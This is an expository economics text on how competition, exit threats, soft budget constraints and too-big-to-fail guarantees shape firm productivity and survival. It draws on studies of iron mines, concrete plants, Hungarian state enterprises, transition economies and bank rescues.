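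Schmitz split the growth in labour productivity at the Minnesota mines into its sources, much as Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan did for American manufacturing. Whichever year he compared with 1980, improvement within mines explained at least 73% of the gain and closures no more than 7%. The first mine to close for good had been about as productive as the average in 1980, so its closure did not raise the industry's productivity. Foreign competition raised productivity almost entirely through the threat it posed to the surviving mines, and their improvement ended the Brazilian threat in the region.

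Competition among the local mines had not achieved this because they all had the same costly routine. The miners' union and the townships held much of the rent, the union through well-paid jobs and the townships through a tax worth about 10% of the ore's value. *Mining Surplus* (Greenwood and Weiss, 2013) models the case and describes the old surplus as divided between business and unions. A new local mine would have faced the same union, taxes and work rules, as Inland Steel's did when it opened in the late 1970s. In the evolutionary analogy, selection cannot remove a trait that every firm shares, so change required an outsider with lower costs.

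Schmitz also compared iron ore with American steelmaking, which suffered badly in the 1980s but was certain to survive in some form. Steelmaking made much more technical progress, yet its labour productivity rose by 63%, compared with 103% in iron ore. Australian and Brazilian mines, which faced little new competition, improved very little. The iron ore case is a single episode in an industry with unusually rigid rules, so the size of its gain can't be used to predict the effect of competition elsewhere.

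### Concrete, and what Backus found

Ready-mix concrete allows a broader test. It begins to harden in the truck, so plants compete only with others nearby, and the United States has hundreds of nearly separate markets for the same product. Syverson (2004), in *Market Structure and Productivity*, argued that where customers are close together, plants are too, so builders can easily switch plants to get a better price. High-cost plants then close because they cannot charge enough to cover their fixed costs. If so, denser markets should have fewer very unproductive plants.

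Syverson compared local concrete markets by the number of construction workers per square mile. Concrete makes up only about 2% of construction costs, so cheap concrete is unlikely to cause a building boom. Where density was one standard deviation higher, productivity was 9.4% higher for a plant at the tenth percentile of its local market, but only 2.2% higher for the median plant. In a companion study across manufacturing industries, Syverson (2004) also found that productivity is lower on average and varies more where transport costs, product differences or advertising make it harder to switch supplier.

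This looks like a rising exit threshold that cuts off the bottom of the distribution. Syverson noted, however, that the threat of competition might also make plants improve, and he did not try to separate the two explanations. If plants improve because their managers fear bankruptcy, the weakest should respond most, which would also raise the bottom more than the middle.

Backus studied the question using census records of the same industry from 1982, 1987 and 1992. He measured competition by the number of plants per square mile, and used building permits and road spending to isolate differences in competition that came from demand rather than from the plants themselves. Plants in markets one standard deviation more competitive were about 4% more productive. He then tried three ways of dividing this effect into improvement within plants and selection among them.

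He first checked whether more productive plants had a larger share of output in competitive markets. Competition raised the average productivity of plants but had no detectable effect on how closely a plant's market share followed its productivity. Selection, in the sense of the replicator equation, seemed no stronger where there were more competitors.

The census includes only plants that survived, so Backus then modelled the decision to close and used each plant's earlier productivity to correct for this. Doubling the number of plants in a market raised productivity by about 3.2% through changes within plants and by about 0.3% through selection, though the selection effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. (The paper's text gives 4.56% and 0.46%, which are the effects of a one-unit rise in the logarithm of the number of plants, or about 2.7 times as many plants.) This calculation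 assumes that plants cannot influence how their own underlying productivity develops, for instance by doing research.

Backus's third test needed fewer assumptions. If competition works only by closing bad plants, it should raise productivity at the bottom of each market and hardly at all at the top, since the best plants were never going to close. He found effects of similar size at both ends, which closures alone cannot explain.

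About a third of concrete plants disappeared between one census and the next, and earlier studies had shown that the less productive ones were more likely to go. Backus found that this selection was no stricter where competition was stronger, or at least not by enough to explain the difference in productivity. In the terms of the Price equation, competition increased the average change within plants and left the covariance between performance and growth about the same.

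This evidence separates two claims that people often confuse when they describe markets in evolutionary terms. The first is that competition changes the population of firms, because those with bad routines die out and those with good ones spread. Backus's evidence gives that claim little support as an account of what extra competition does in the concrete industry. The second is that firms under competitive pressure come to behave in certain ways, whichever of them survive, and the concrete plants and the iron mines both support it. Unlike animals facing extinction, managers and miners can see that closure is near and act to avoid it, so the exit threshold matters even when few firms fall below it.

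The difference also affects how long the damage from market power is likely to last. Selection takes many periods to move a backlog of workers out of inefficient firms, but a sheltered firm that has only become slack can recover much sooner, as the mines did within a few years, if someone there still knows how to do the work properly.

Findings from the concrete industry may not apply well to industries such as American retailing, where the main differences are between old and new kinds of firm. Competitive pressure presumably could not have turned a corner shop into a branch of a national chain.

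### Dominance as a prize for efficiency

Economists often infer market power from concentration, the share of sales held by an industry's largest firms. Harold Demsetz objected in 1973 that a large share may result from selection. If one firm has lower costs than its rivals and takes sales from them, the industry becomes concentrated and its leader becomes profitable, without collusion or barriers to entry. He reasoned that if concentration let firms raise prices together, small firms in concentrated industries should also earn more than small firms elsewhere, but in American tax data they did not.

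The same is true in the replicator equation, where a high A quickly gives the best firm a large market share. Demsetz's argument explains how a firm came to dominate, but it explains little about what keeps the firm efficient afterwards. The monopolist in the example may have won its market with a unit cost of 20. Once its competitors have gone, it can let that cost rise to 65 before it has to close, unless a rival can return or a raider can buy it.

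A firm's markup is the ratio of its price to the cost of producing one more unit. In *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications* (2020), Jan De Loecker, Jan Eeckhout and Gabriel Unger estimated that the average markup of American firms rose from 1.21 in 1980 to 1.61 in 2016. The median firm's markup hardly changed. The average rose because the highest markups grew and sales moved towards the firms that charged them.

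So sales had been moving to firms with high markups. A high markup can be a sign of efficiency. In the example, the monopolist with a unit cost of 20 has a markup of 3, while the one with a unit cost of 60 has a markup of only 1.33. David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi's *Productivity and Misallocation in General Equilibrium* (2020) attributes about half of American productivity growth between 1997 and 2015 to this movement of sales. A firm with a high markup produces too little, in that customers value another unit at much more than it would cost to make, so total output is worth more when such firms expand.

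In *From Good to Bad Concentration?* (2020), Matias Covarrubias, Germán Gutiérrez and Thomas Philippon found that concentration in the 1990s mostly went with tougher price competition and more productive leading firms, as Demsetz would have expected. After 2000 it went with higher prices, less investment and slower productivity growth. The change coincides with the weakening link between firms' productivity and their growth that Decker and colleagues found, though neither finding shows what caused the other.

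Joseph Schumpeter defended rents differently in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), arguing that large profits pay for innovation and last only until somebody invents something better. A firm whose price just covers its costs has nothing left to spend on research, and the same would be true of a frontier AI company. Rents could then weaken selection while speeding up learning within firms, and the gain might outweigh the loss. In *Competition and Innovation* (2005), Philippe Aghion and colleagues found some support for a limited version of this in British industries. Firms produced the largest number of influential patents at intermediate levels of competition, and fewer where it was very weak or very strong.

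Backus's results cannot settle whether rents encourage innovation, because his main estimate assumes that plants do no research, and concrete plants do little of it. Rents alone do not make a firm innovate. The Minnesota mines earned rents throughout the 1970s while output per hour barely changed, and much of the money went on wages, local taxes and machines that stood idle until the right repairman arrived.

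## Soft budget constraints: why sponsors keep paying for failing firms

A monopolist can make its customers pay for its slack, but it still has to close once its costs exceed what they will pay. The Hungarian economist János Kornai studied state enterprises in socialist Eastern Europe that did not face this limit. They could lose money year after year and stay open because the state covered their losses. Kornai said that such firms had a soft budget constraint, and in *Economics of Shortage* (1980) he based an account of the whole socialist economy on the idea. Marginal Revolution's *Janos Kornai and the soft budget constraint* (2021) excerpts an appreciation of Kornai in which Gérard Roland retraces the argument. An enterprise that expects somebody else to cover its losses barely responds to prices, so it orders more materials and machines than it would if it had to pay for them out of its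 sales. When every enterprise does this, the economy runs short of almost everything.

### Budget limits, supporting organisations and expectations

*Understanding the Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, Maskin and Roland, 2003) proposed a definition that applies to market economies as well. It involves an organisation, such as a firm, hospital or town council, that must ordinarily cover its spending from its income, and cut back or close if it keeps running a deficit. A supporting organisation, such as a ministry, bank or parent company, stands ready to cover some or all of the deficit. The supported organisation must also expect this help and act differently because of it.

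A rescue that nobody expected is only a transfer of money. If a government unexpectedly saves a shipyard, the hope of rescue cannot have made the yard's managers careless, although managers at other yards may be careless from then on. János Kornai and Ágnes Matits drew the same conclusion in *Acta Oeconomica* (1984). They thought it pointless to call one firm's budget soft in 1978 and another's hard in 1980, because firms form their expectations from the long experience of many firms.

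Kornai and colleagues classified sponsors' motives for paying. An investor may pay again to recover part of what it has already put in. A state may feel responsible for its enterprises much as a parent does for a child, and politicians may fear losing votes if a large employer closes. Officials who approved the original funding may want to hide their mistake, and some sponsors pay because they have taken bribes. A government may also worry about the damage to other firms, which is why it rescues firms judged too big to fail.

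The sponsor's motive determines which firms survive. An investor who wants his money back will drop a project that can no longer repay any of it. A politician who fears unemployment will favour firms with many workers. An official protecting his reputation will support the projects he approved. A government that removes one motive, for example by selling its factories, may leave the others in place.

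A fixed subsidy can look like a soft budget constraint. If the state pays a dairy 50 a year whatever its results, the dairy can survive with higher costs than before, but it still keeps all the money it saves. If the state instead covers 80% of the dairy's losses, a loss-making dairy keeps only a fifth of each unit it saves. The two schemes may cost the state the same in an average year, but the fixed subsidy gives managers a stronger incentive to control costs.

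A sponsor, like an insurer, pays out after a loss, but it usually collects no premium and decides afterwards what to cover. An insurer charges a premium, names in advance the events it will cover, such as a fire, and tries to exclude losses the customer could have avoided.

A firm can borrow and still face a hard budget as long as it must repay. Kornai and Matits judged how hard credit was by whether banks lent to the firms with the best prospects or to those in trouble, and by whether they enforced the contract when a borrower could not pay. They thought the interest rate was a poor guide. Taxes are also compatible with a hard budget if firms cannot bargain over them. Besides helping weak firms, a state can soften budgets by taking away the profits of strong ones, because success then brings little reward.

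### Why a lender finishes a project it should never have started

Most early explanations of soft budgets were political. Dewatripont and Maskin (1995), in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*, showed that a lender who cares only about profit can also end up funding failing firms.

A manager asks a bank for 10 to start a project. A good project is finished after one period and returns 15. A poor project returns nothing after one period and needs another 10 to finish, after which it returns 14. A poor project therefore costs 20 and returns 14, so nobody should start it. The manager knows which kind of project she has, but the bank finds out only after it has spent the first 10. The manager also gets benefits the bank cannot take from her, such as experience, reputation or perks. She gains 3 from a finished poor project and loses 1 if the bank stops it halfway,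 because of the effort she put into setting it up.

| | Good project | Poor project, stopped | Poor project, finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | +5 | −10 | −6 |
| Manager | +2 | −1 | +3 |

The bank would like to threaten to stop any project that is unfinished after one period. If managers believed the threat, those with poor projects would not apply, since they would lose 1. But once the bank has spent the first 10, it can either accept a loss of 10 or spend another 10, get 14 back and lose only 6. Writing the threat into the contract does not help, because after the first period both sides would rather cancel the contract. Managers foresee this, so they propose poor projects and the bank finishes them.

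The earlier test for a subsidy, whether the lender charges enough to cover its risk, misses this case. The second loan, of 10, brings in 14 and looks very profitable. The loss appears only when both loans are counted together.

The problem may not show up on the bank's balance sheet either. If 80 out of 100 applicants have good projects, the bank earns 400 on those and loses 120 on the rest, for a profit of 280. It could have made 400 if it had been able to refuse. When fewer than about 55% of projects are good, lending loses money overall, so the bank stops lending and the good projects go unfunded too.

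Dewatripont and Maskin concluded that a central lender concerned with everyone's welfare would refinance poor projects even more readily than one that seeks profit. Suppose that finishing another poor project would cost 10 more and return only 8. A profit-seeking bank would stop it. A planner who also counts the manager's benefit of 3 would compare 11 with 10 and carry on.

Their model explains why a sponsor pays a second time, but it fits a half-built factory better than an enterprise that loses money every year. In the second case, the sponsor may be putting off a larger cost. If closing a plant would cost the government 30 in unemployment benefits and unrest, while keeping it open costs 5 a year, a minister who expects to leave office in three years will spend 15 to avoid spending 30. If his successors do the same, within a few more terms the state will have paid more than the closure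 would have cost.

### Why many small lenders can refuse

Now suppose the first lender has only 10. If the project turns out to be poor, another lender must provide the money to finish it. Dewatripont and Maskin show why that lender may refuse even though a single large bank would have paid.

The value of a half-finished project depends on how well the first lender supervises it. Suppose a completed poor project sells for 35 if it succeeds and for nothing if it fails, and more supervision raises the chance of success at an increasing cost. A large bank does best by supervising until the chance is 80%. The expected sale price is then 28, and the bank spends 14 on supervision, which leaves the return of 14 shown in the table.

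A second lender cannot see how carefully the first one has supervised. If it believes the project has an 80% chance of success, it asks for 12.5 if the project succeeds, to get its 10 back on average. But then the first lender keeps only 22.5 of the 35, and with less to gain it supervises less, which lowers the chance of success to 51%. Expecting this, the second lender asks for 19.4, which leaves the first with 15.6 and lowers the chance to 36%. The second lender then has to ask for 28.1, and the chance drops to 16%. At that point it would need more than 60 from a project that can bring in at most 35, so it does not lend and the project stops. Managers with poor projects know this and do not apply.

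The small lender benefits from being unable to finish poor projects, because it does not attract them and so earns 5 on every project it funds. If lenders compete, it can offer good managers slightly better terms than a large bank, which has to recover its losses on poor projects. In the model, small lenders therefore drive out the large banks, and poor projects no longer get funded.

Dewatripont and Maskin also mention a simpler reason for the same result, which is that many creditors find it harder than one to agree on a new deal. A lender's available money matters rather than its size, so a huge bank that has already lent everything is in the same position as a small one. On this view, a government's budget constraints are soft because it can print the money to refinance a project.

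Refusing further funding does not always deter managers from proposing poor projects. A manager who gains something even from a project that the lender stops, perhaps two years of a good salary, will apply anyway. And if a poor project is worth finishing even with an outside lender's weaker supervision, small lenders cannot credibly refuse to keep funding it either. Large banks then drive them out because they supervise better.

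### What refusal costs slow projects

Some good projects also take a long time. Suppose an able manager can choose between the quick project, which costs 10 and returns 15, and a slow one, which costs 20 over two periods and returns 30. The slow project earns twice the profit, but after one period it looks exactly like a poor project because neither is finished.

Small lenders assume that an unfinished project is probably poor, so they refuse to refinance it. Able managers expect this and choose quick projects. The only unfinished projects are then poor ones, which confirms the lenders' assumption. Dewatripont and Maskin show that an economy can stay in this state no matter how few poor managers it has.

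The economy could also reach a better outcome. If large banks dominate, able managers can count on a second loan and choose slow projects. The banks then fund poor managers too, and supervise them only lightly because most unfinished projects are fine. With 80 able managers out of 100, the able ones bring in about 755 after supervision costs and the poor ones lose about 300, for a total of 456. Small lenders funding only quick projects would bring in 400. With 90 able managers, the totals are 714 with large banks and 450 with small lenders. If fewer than about 77 are able, the losses on poor projects outweigh the gains on slow ones, and the economy is better off with lenders who refuse second loans.

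A lender that finishes poor projects may therefore have made a reasonable bargain. Economists at the time contrasted American and British firms, which raised money from dispersed investors and seemed impatient, with German and Japanese firms, which had long relationships with large banks. Dewatripont and Maskin suggested that the model might fit this contrast, but they did not test it.

### Paying in instalments

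A sponsor can try to escape the dilemma by learning a project's quality earlier. Once a project is under way, a lender continues whenever the remaining cost is less than the finished project will return. The poor project in the example costs 20 and returns 14, so the lender's threat to stop is credible as long as it has spent less than 6. If the lender pays 5 first and can tell the quality by then, it stops, because finishing would cost 15 and return 14. A manager with a poor project then has no reason to apply.

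Venture capital funds, which buy stakes in young companies, usually pay in rounds of this kind. In *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital* (1995), Paul Gompers studied 794 companies backed by such funds. The funds checked more often on companies that had few physical assets to sell and spent heavily on research. Those are the companies whose failure would cost investors most.

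Paying in instalments does not by itself commit a funder to refuse the later ones. The poor project was already funded in two instalments of 10, and the bank paid both. Staging disciplines managers only if an early stage is cheap and shows how good the project is. That is easier for a restaurant chain, which can open one restaurant first, than for a new drug or a chip factory, where most of the money may be spent before anyone knows whether it works.

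Investors can also limit their own ability to rescue failing firms. A fund with a fixed amount of money cannot rescue every company it owns. Some investors require an outsider to lead the next funding round, so the company must persuade someone who doesn't know everything they know. Both limits also make it harder to keep funding a slow project that deserves the money, for the reason Dewatripont and Maskin give. A fund that can always raise more money from its own backers has a soft budget constraint itself.

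### What was left of profit in Hungary

Kornai and Matits measured how far a government could separate a firm's reward from its performance. They used the accounts of all Hungarian state-owned firms from 1975 to 1980 (1,636 firms in the last year). Hungary had been trying since 1968 to make its enterprises respond to profit, so it should have had harder budget constraints than its neighbours.

For each firm they calculated an "original" profit, the profit it would have made that year without direct state taxes or subsidies. They then traced how the state's adjustments changed that profit into the amount the firm was left with. The Ministry of Finance counted 228 separate taxes, subsidies and other measures that affected profits. In 1980 firms received subsidies equal to 109% of their total original profit and paid taxes equal to 128% of it.

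About 24% of firms made a loss before redistribution, and only 0.18% did afterwards. The number of firms with profits above 30% of their assets fell from 168 to 8. Across all state firms, the correlation between profitability before and after redistribution was 0.22, so original profitability accounted for about 5% of the variation in final profitability. In industry the correlation was practically zero. It was much higher for state farms, at 0.73, perhaps because these farms worked alongside cooperatives and private plots whose owners cared about profit.

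Neither survival nor growth depended on profit. Over five years, 6.5% of firms closed or merged with others, while more than 20% had made original losses throughout. In most branches of industry, the firms about to disappear had been more profitable than those that survived. In light industry in 1978, the survivors had an original return on assets of 8.8%, compared with 21.5% for the firms that disappeared the next year. Officials decided which firms to wind up, and sometimes merged a profitable one into a weaker one. A firm's original profitability also had no notable correlation with how much it invested in any of the following years.

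In the Price equation, the slope of growth on profit was thus close to zero, and for closures it may have been negative. Kornai and Matits could not establish what the state rewarded instead. Hungarian economists suspected that large firms, firms in priority sectors and firms with good connections did better, but the accounts were not enough to confirm or refute this. The study therefore shows that selection on profit had relaxed, but not whether selection had also shifted to other traits.

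The figures are imperfect evidence of efficiency because the state also set many prices. A well-run coal mine might have lost money because its prices were set too low, and a subsidy would then have corrected its result rather than hidden bad management. Kornai and Matits did not claim that original profit measured efficiency. They argued that, whatever the reason for each payment, managers had learned that good relations with the authorities mattered more than how customers received their products. They also thought that modest redistribution under clear and stable rules would not soften a budget, but Hungary's rules changed constantly, often after firms had lobbied. Officials promised stricter discipline in the late 1970s, but the 1980 accounts showed no sign of it.

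### Hardening budgets after 1989

When the socialist governments fell, their successors could cut off the money. Poland acted quickly. In January 1990 it freed most prices, cut subsidies, raised interest rates and opened its markets to imports, but left most large factories in state hands. In *Transforming State Enterprises in Poland* (1993), Brian Pinto, Marek Belka and Stefan Krajewski found that many state manufacturers dismissed workers, changed their products and looked for new customers before privatisation. Like the Minnesota iron mines, they improved under the threat of closure. Because the reforms came at the same time, the study cannot separate the effect of harder budgets from that of foreign competition. Some managers may also have been preparing for a sale.

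Hungary tried to force failing firms out directly. A law that took effect in 1992 required managers to begin reorganisation or liquidation if a debt of any size was more than 90 days overdue. Thousands of firms filed within months, and in 1993 parliament removed the automatic trigger. John Bonin and Mark Schaffer describe the experiment in *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode* (1999). The law caused more firms to close, but because overdue bills triggered it, it could close solvent firms that were short of cash as well as hopeless ones.

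Russia and Ukraine provide better evidence that selection itself grew stronger. J. David Brown and John Earle (2002), in *Job Reallocation and Productivity Growth under Alternative Economic Systems and Policies*, found that few jobs moved between firms in Soviet industry, and that these moves had little to do with firms' relative productivity. After liberalisation, more jobs moved, and increasingly towards productive firms. The change came sooner in Russia, which reformed faster than Ukraine. In the replicator equation, this is a rise in A from a very low level, although liberalisation changed much more than firms' budgets.

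Simeon Djankov and Peter Murrell reviewed more than a hundred studies of how firms changed for their paper *Enterprise Restructuring in Transition* (2002). They found that firms with harder budgets generally restructured more. Privatised firms generally did too, at least in Central and Eastern Europe, but privatisation had much less effect in the former Soviet Union. Selling firms to outside investors worked better than handing them to their own managers and workers.

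Many reformers had hoped that privatisation would harden budgets by itself, since a state has less reason to rescue a firm it no longer owns. The Czech Republic privatised its enterprises by letting citizens exchange vouchers for shares. Many citizens passed their vouchers to investment funds, and the main banks, in which the state kept large stakes, ran several of the biggest funds. The same bank could lend to a firm and manage a fund that owned part of it. Although the firms were formally private, many could still borrow from a bank that had good reason not to expose the firms' losses. By the end of the 1990s the state was taking over the banks' bad loans and selling the banks to foreign owners.

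In Russia, managers and workers acquired most of the shares in many firms, and support continued in less visible ways. The authorities let firms pay their taxes and energy bills late or not at all. Mark Schaffer argued in *Do Firms in Transition Economies Have Soft Budget Constraints?* (1998) that unpaid taxes had become the main source of soft budget constraints in these economies, while suppliers and, in the more advanced reformers, banks had mostly become stricter. A government that has stopped paying subsidies and owns no shares can therefore still keep a firm alive by not collecting what it is owed.

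The effects of privatisation on productivity varied by country. In *The Productivity Effects of Privatization*, Brown, Earle and Telegdy (2006) followed manufacturing firms for years before and after their sale. They estimated that privatisation raised productivity by about 15% in Romania, 8% in Hungary and 2% in Ukraine, and lowered it by about 3% in Russia. Firms sold to foreign investors gained between 18% and 35% in all four countries. Foreign owners may have brought money and skills as well as having less access to local officials, so their larger gains may not be due only to harder budgets. But if privatisation by itself hardened budgets, it should not have raised productivity in Romania and lowered it in Russia.

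Hard budgets cannot replace a change of owner. *The Limits of Discipline* (2000), by Roman Frydman, Cheryl Gray, Marek Hessel and colleagues, compared medium-sized manufacturers in the Czech Republic, Hungary and Poland. State firms were less reliable borrowers than privatised ones, and the state, as their creditor, bore most of the resulting losses. State firms were less reliable partly because they were worse at increasing their sales, and threats to cut off their money did not fix that. Frydman and colleagues concluded that strict enforcement would have closed some firms that a new owner could have made profitable.

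## Guarantees to firms judged too big to fail

A firm is too big to fail if its collapse would do so much damage that people expect a government to prevent it. When lenders expect a rescue that nobody has promised, economists call it an implicit guarantee. Lenders charge a large bank less interest if they think a government would repay them, so the prospect of a rescue lowers the bank's costs every year, even though it may go for decades without needing one. The Hungarian enterprises that Kornai and Matits studied, in contrast, received help nearly every year, so their managers knew what to expect.

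### How an expected rescue lowers costs

Suppose a firm owes 100 and has a 5% chance of defaulting each year. If it defaults, its lenders lose 40. Their average loss is 2 a year, so they charge 2 more in interest than they would charge a borrower certain to pay. This extra interest is the spread. Real lenders also want a reward for bearing risk, which this example leaves out. If lenders expect the government to repay them in full in three defaults out of four, their average loss and the spread both fall to 0.5.

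The firm therefore saves 1.5 a year. A smaller rival with the same debt and the same chance of default, but no hope of rescue, can spend 1 a year less on running its business and still have higher total costs. The larger firm can undercut it and take its customers. Competition is as strong as before, since customers still choose the cheaper firm, but selection now favours size over efficiency. The rival could match the larger firm's total costs only if lenders put the chance of a rescue at 50% or less.

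The guarantee also rewards mergers. Two firms that each owe 100 and are too small to expect a rescue pay a total spread of 4 a year. If merging makes them too big to fail, the combined firm pays 1 and saves 3. The merger is profitable even if the combined firm wastes 2 a year more than the two did separately.

The guarantee also encourages the firm to take risks. Suppose the firm could enter a business that earns an extra 1.2 a year but doubles its chance of default. Without a guarantee, its spread would rise from 2 to 4, so it would stay out. With the guarantee, the spread rises only from 0.5 to 1, so the firm enters and gains 0.7, while the average yearly cost to taxpayers rises from 1.5 to 3. Economists call this tendency to take more risk when somebody else bears part of the loss moral hazard.

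A firm can borrow cheaply before a bailout as long as lenders expect to get their money back, even if the government would dismiss the managers and leave the shareholders with nothing.

### Why governments pay

Lenders have good reason to expect rescues, since letting a large bank fail can do enormous damage. Suppose a bank owes its depositors 90 and holds loans that will bring in 100 over time but would fetch only 80 if sold this week. The bank can repay its depositors if they wait. But if they expect others to withdraw, they have reason to withdraw first, and the bank fails. A believable promise to repay everyone can stop such a panic, sometimes at no cost.

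A failing bank can also bring down the firms it trades with. Darrell Duffie, a finance economist at Stanford, argues that lenders before 2008 were right to expect large spillovers if a big bank failed. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, it set off contagion because nobody had developed a safe way to wind up a large bank.

Spillovers from a firm's failure do not always justify rescuing that firm. *Bailouts in Financial Networks* (2021) models banks that owe each other money. In one example, rescuing the largest bank would be expensive and would mainly help its biggest creditor. It is better in this case to give the largest bank no money, let that creditor go bankrupt and rescue the banks the creditor owes.

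Critics reply that each rescue makes lenders surer of the next one. The lender in Dewatripont and Maskin's model cannot credibly refuse a second loan. A government has the same problem, and its refusal would also hurt bystanders. Even publishing rules for rescues could make matters worse. *Overt and Covert Bailouts* (Block 1992) recounts that when the head of Congress's audit office asked for such rules in 1984, the Commerce Department replied that they would make aid look inevitable and encourage firms to ask for it. Block still wanted rules, provided they made clear that rescues would be rare.

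Casey and Posner (2015), in *A Framework for Bailout Regulation*, weigh the economic damage of a firm's failure against moral hazard. One way to limit moral hazard is to help only when the whole financial system is in trouble, and then to help every institution. A bank cannot bring about a system-wide rescue just by taking more risk itself, although many banks may still take the same risk together. The Minneapolis Fed's *Bailouts are good* describes economist Javier Bianchi's model, which compares this policy with selective rescues and with a policy that also taxes debt to discourage overborrowing.

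### What the guarantee was worth to large banks

The simplest way to measure the guarantee is to compare what large and small banks pay to borrow, after allowing for risk. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, did this in *Large Bank Holding Companies* (2014). It ran 42 statistical models for each year from 2006 to 2013, varying how it measured size, risk and how easily investors could sell the bonds. In all 42, a bank with $1 trillion in assets paid less on its bonds in 2008 and 2009 than an equally risky bank with $10 billion. In more than half the models for 2011 to 2013, the larger bank paid more.

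GAO also reviewed sixteen earlier studies, which generally found a similar decline. In one, the advantage of large American institutions fell from about 100 basis points (one percentage point) in 2009 to about 40 in 2011.

Calmer markets could explain much of this. If the firm in the example had a 1% chance of default instead of 5%, the guarantee would save it only 0.3 a year, even if lenders were just as sure of a rescue. When GAO assumed that banks were still as risky as in the crisis, its models suggested that large banks might have kept their advantage. Anginer (2014) told a Senate committee that it is very hard to separate the chance that a bank gets into trouble from the chance that the government rescues it.

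Another approach measures how strongly lenders react to risk. In the example, doubling the chance of default adds 2 to the small firm's spread but only 0.5 to the large firm's. Acharya and Anginer found that before the Dodd-Frank Act, the main reform after the crisis, spreads in the United States responded less to risk at large financial firms than at small ones or at large firms outside finance. After 2012 the response no longer differed by size. *Funding advantage and market discipline in the Canadian banking sector* (2025) reports that during the crisis, when a government rescue probably seemed more certain, the risks of individual banks no longer explained what they paid to borrow.

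Large firms also borrow more cheaply in industries where nobody expects a rescue. *Are Borrowing Costs of Large Financial Firms Unusual* (2015) finds that size lowers borrowing costs no more in finance than elsewhere, and that spreads depend more on size in several other industries. Comparisons of large and small banks therefore probably overstate how much the guarantee lowers large banks' borrowing costs.

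Berndt, Duffie and Zhu (2025), in *The Decline of Too Big to Fail*, compared the largest American banks before and after the 2008 financial crisis. They estimated the banks' risk of insolvency from the prices of their shares and share options, and lenders' expected losses from the price of the banks' debt. If lenders charge more when insolvency is no more likely, they probably expect less government help for the banks. At the same risk of insolvency, the banks paid roughly 170% more for wholesale debt, which is borrowing from professional investors, after the crisis than before it.

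*Still too big to fail?* (2025), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, puts the market-implied chance that the government would not rescue an insolvent bank at about 5% before the crisis and 10% to 20% afterwards, so lenders still thought a rescue about 87% likely on average. A rescue can still be this likely even though costs rose 170%, as the spread example shows. When the chance of no rescue rises from 5% to 13%, the spread rises 160%, from 0.10 to 0.26. Without any guarantee the spread would be 2, so on these figures the bank keeps most of the subsidy.

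But its size depends heavily on the model. Duffie (2020), in *Still Too Big to Fail?*, reported an earlier version of the same research in which the chance of a rescue fell from 65% to about 20%. In the example, that would raise the spread from 0.70 to 1.60 and remove most of the subsidy. Both versions imply that lenders' expected losses more than doubled, but they differ on how much of the guarantee is left.

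Other methods also point to a decline. Falasconi (2025), in *Bailout Expectations, Default Risk and the Dynamics of Bank Credit Spreads*, estimates that a lower expected chance of rescue added 28 basis points to large American banks' spreads after 2010. Weaker business prospects added 18 and tighter regulation took away 12, for a total rise of 34. *Did Too-Big-To-Fail Reforms Work Globally?* (2020), on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, looks at shares instead, since cheap debt also benefits shareholders. Before the reforms began in 2011, investors required a yearly return 2.37 percentage points lower from the most important banks than from other large banks. Afterwards the gap was 1.37 points. It had been 1.57 points before the crisis, so the reforms had brought the subsidy back to roughly its earlier level.

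### Making lenders pay while the bank stays open

When President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, he said that Americans would never again have to pay for Wall Street's mistakes. The act prohibits rescues of individual failing financial firms. To make that prohibition believable, it also created a resolution regime, a system that lets regulators impose losses on a failing bank's owners and lenders without closing the bank.

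Suppose a banking group has assets of 1,000. It owes 820 to depositors and other customers and 120 to holders of long-term bonds issued by its parent company, which leaves 60 for shareholders. If the group loses 80, it is insolvent by 20. Regulators take over the parent company, cancel the shares, write the bonds down by 20 and convert the remaining 100 into shares in a new parent. The bondholders now own the group, which has assets of 920 and owes 820. Its branches open the next morning, and taxpayers have paid nothing. Regulators call the conversion of debt into shares a bail-in.

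A bail-in works only if the parent has issued enough long-term bonds, since short-term lenders would leave at the first sign of trouble. Regulators must also stop trading partners from cancelling their contracts, and foreign regulators must not seize the group's assets in their own countries. The last condition is hard to meet because the most important banks have on average more than 1,000 subsidiaries in over forty jurisdictions, according to Liberty Street Economics. Ordinary bankruptcy is a possible alternative, but Levitin (2019), in *Bankruptcy's Lorelei*, points out that a court has no equivalent of the federal fund that can keep a bank running while nobody knows what its assets are worth.

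Resolution restores the threat of failure for owners and lenders while mostly preserving the bank's staff and routines. It reduces the size advantage only as far as lenders believe that regulators will use it. The Financial Stability Board, an international body of regulators, evaluated the reforms and concluded that they had reduced moral hazard (FSB, 2021), but the evidence was indirect because few banks had gone through resolution.

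European authorities had used these powers inconsistently. In June 2017 they wrote off the shares and junior bonds of Spain's Banco Popular and sold the bank to Santander for one euro. Later that month the Italian government spent almost €5 billion winding down two failing banks near Venice, and their senior bondholders lost nothing.

### The bank failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank in California had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Federal insurance covers up to $250,000 per depositor, which left over 90% of the bank's deposits uninsured. On 12 March regulators also closed Signature Bank in New York and announced that depositors at both banks would get all their money back. They used a legal exception for failures that threaten the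 financial system. Shareholders and some bondholders lost their money, and senior managers lost their jobs. The government recovered the cost of protecting the uninsured depositors, about $16 billion, by charging a special fee, mainly to larger banks.

Neither bank was on the official list of banks important to the global financial system, and in 2018 Congress had freed banks of their size from some of the stricter rules. The government had therefore protected large depositors at banks that few people considered too big to fail. Even so, depositors moved money from regional banks to the largest ones during the panic, as Cecilia Caglio, Jennifer Dlugosz and Marcelo Rezende found in *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Crisis of 2023*. As in the spread example, the largest banks gained market share for reasons unrelated to efficiency.

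Credit Suisse was on the list, and Swiss regulators had a plan for its resolution. When it came close to collapse that March, they did not use the plan. The government arranged for UBS to buy the bank for 3 billion francs, agreed to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and backed large emergency loans. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, argued that resolution would probably have set off an international financial crisis. Investors lost 16 billion francs on the bank's riskiest bonds, but those who held the bonds intended for a bail-in lost nothing. (UBS later gave up the guarantee without having used it.)

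These cases suggest that a large bank's managers and shareholders face a real risk of loss, and that its depositors and most of its lenders have less to fear. Under these conditions, the guarantee keeps lowering the bank's borrowing costs.

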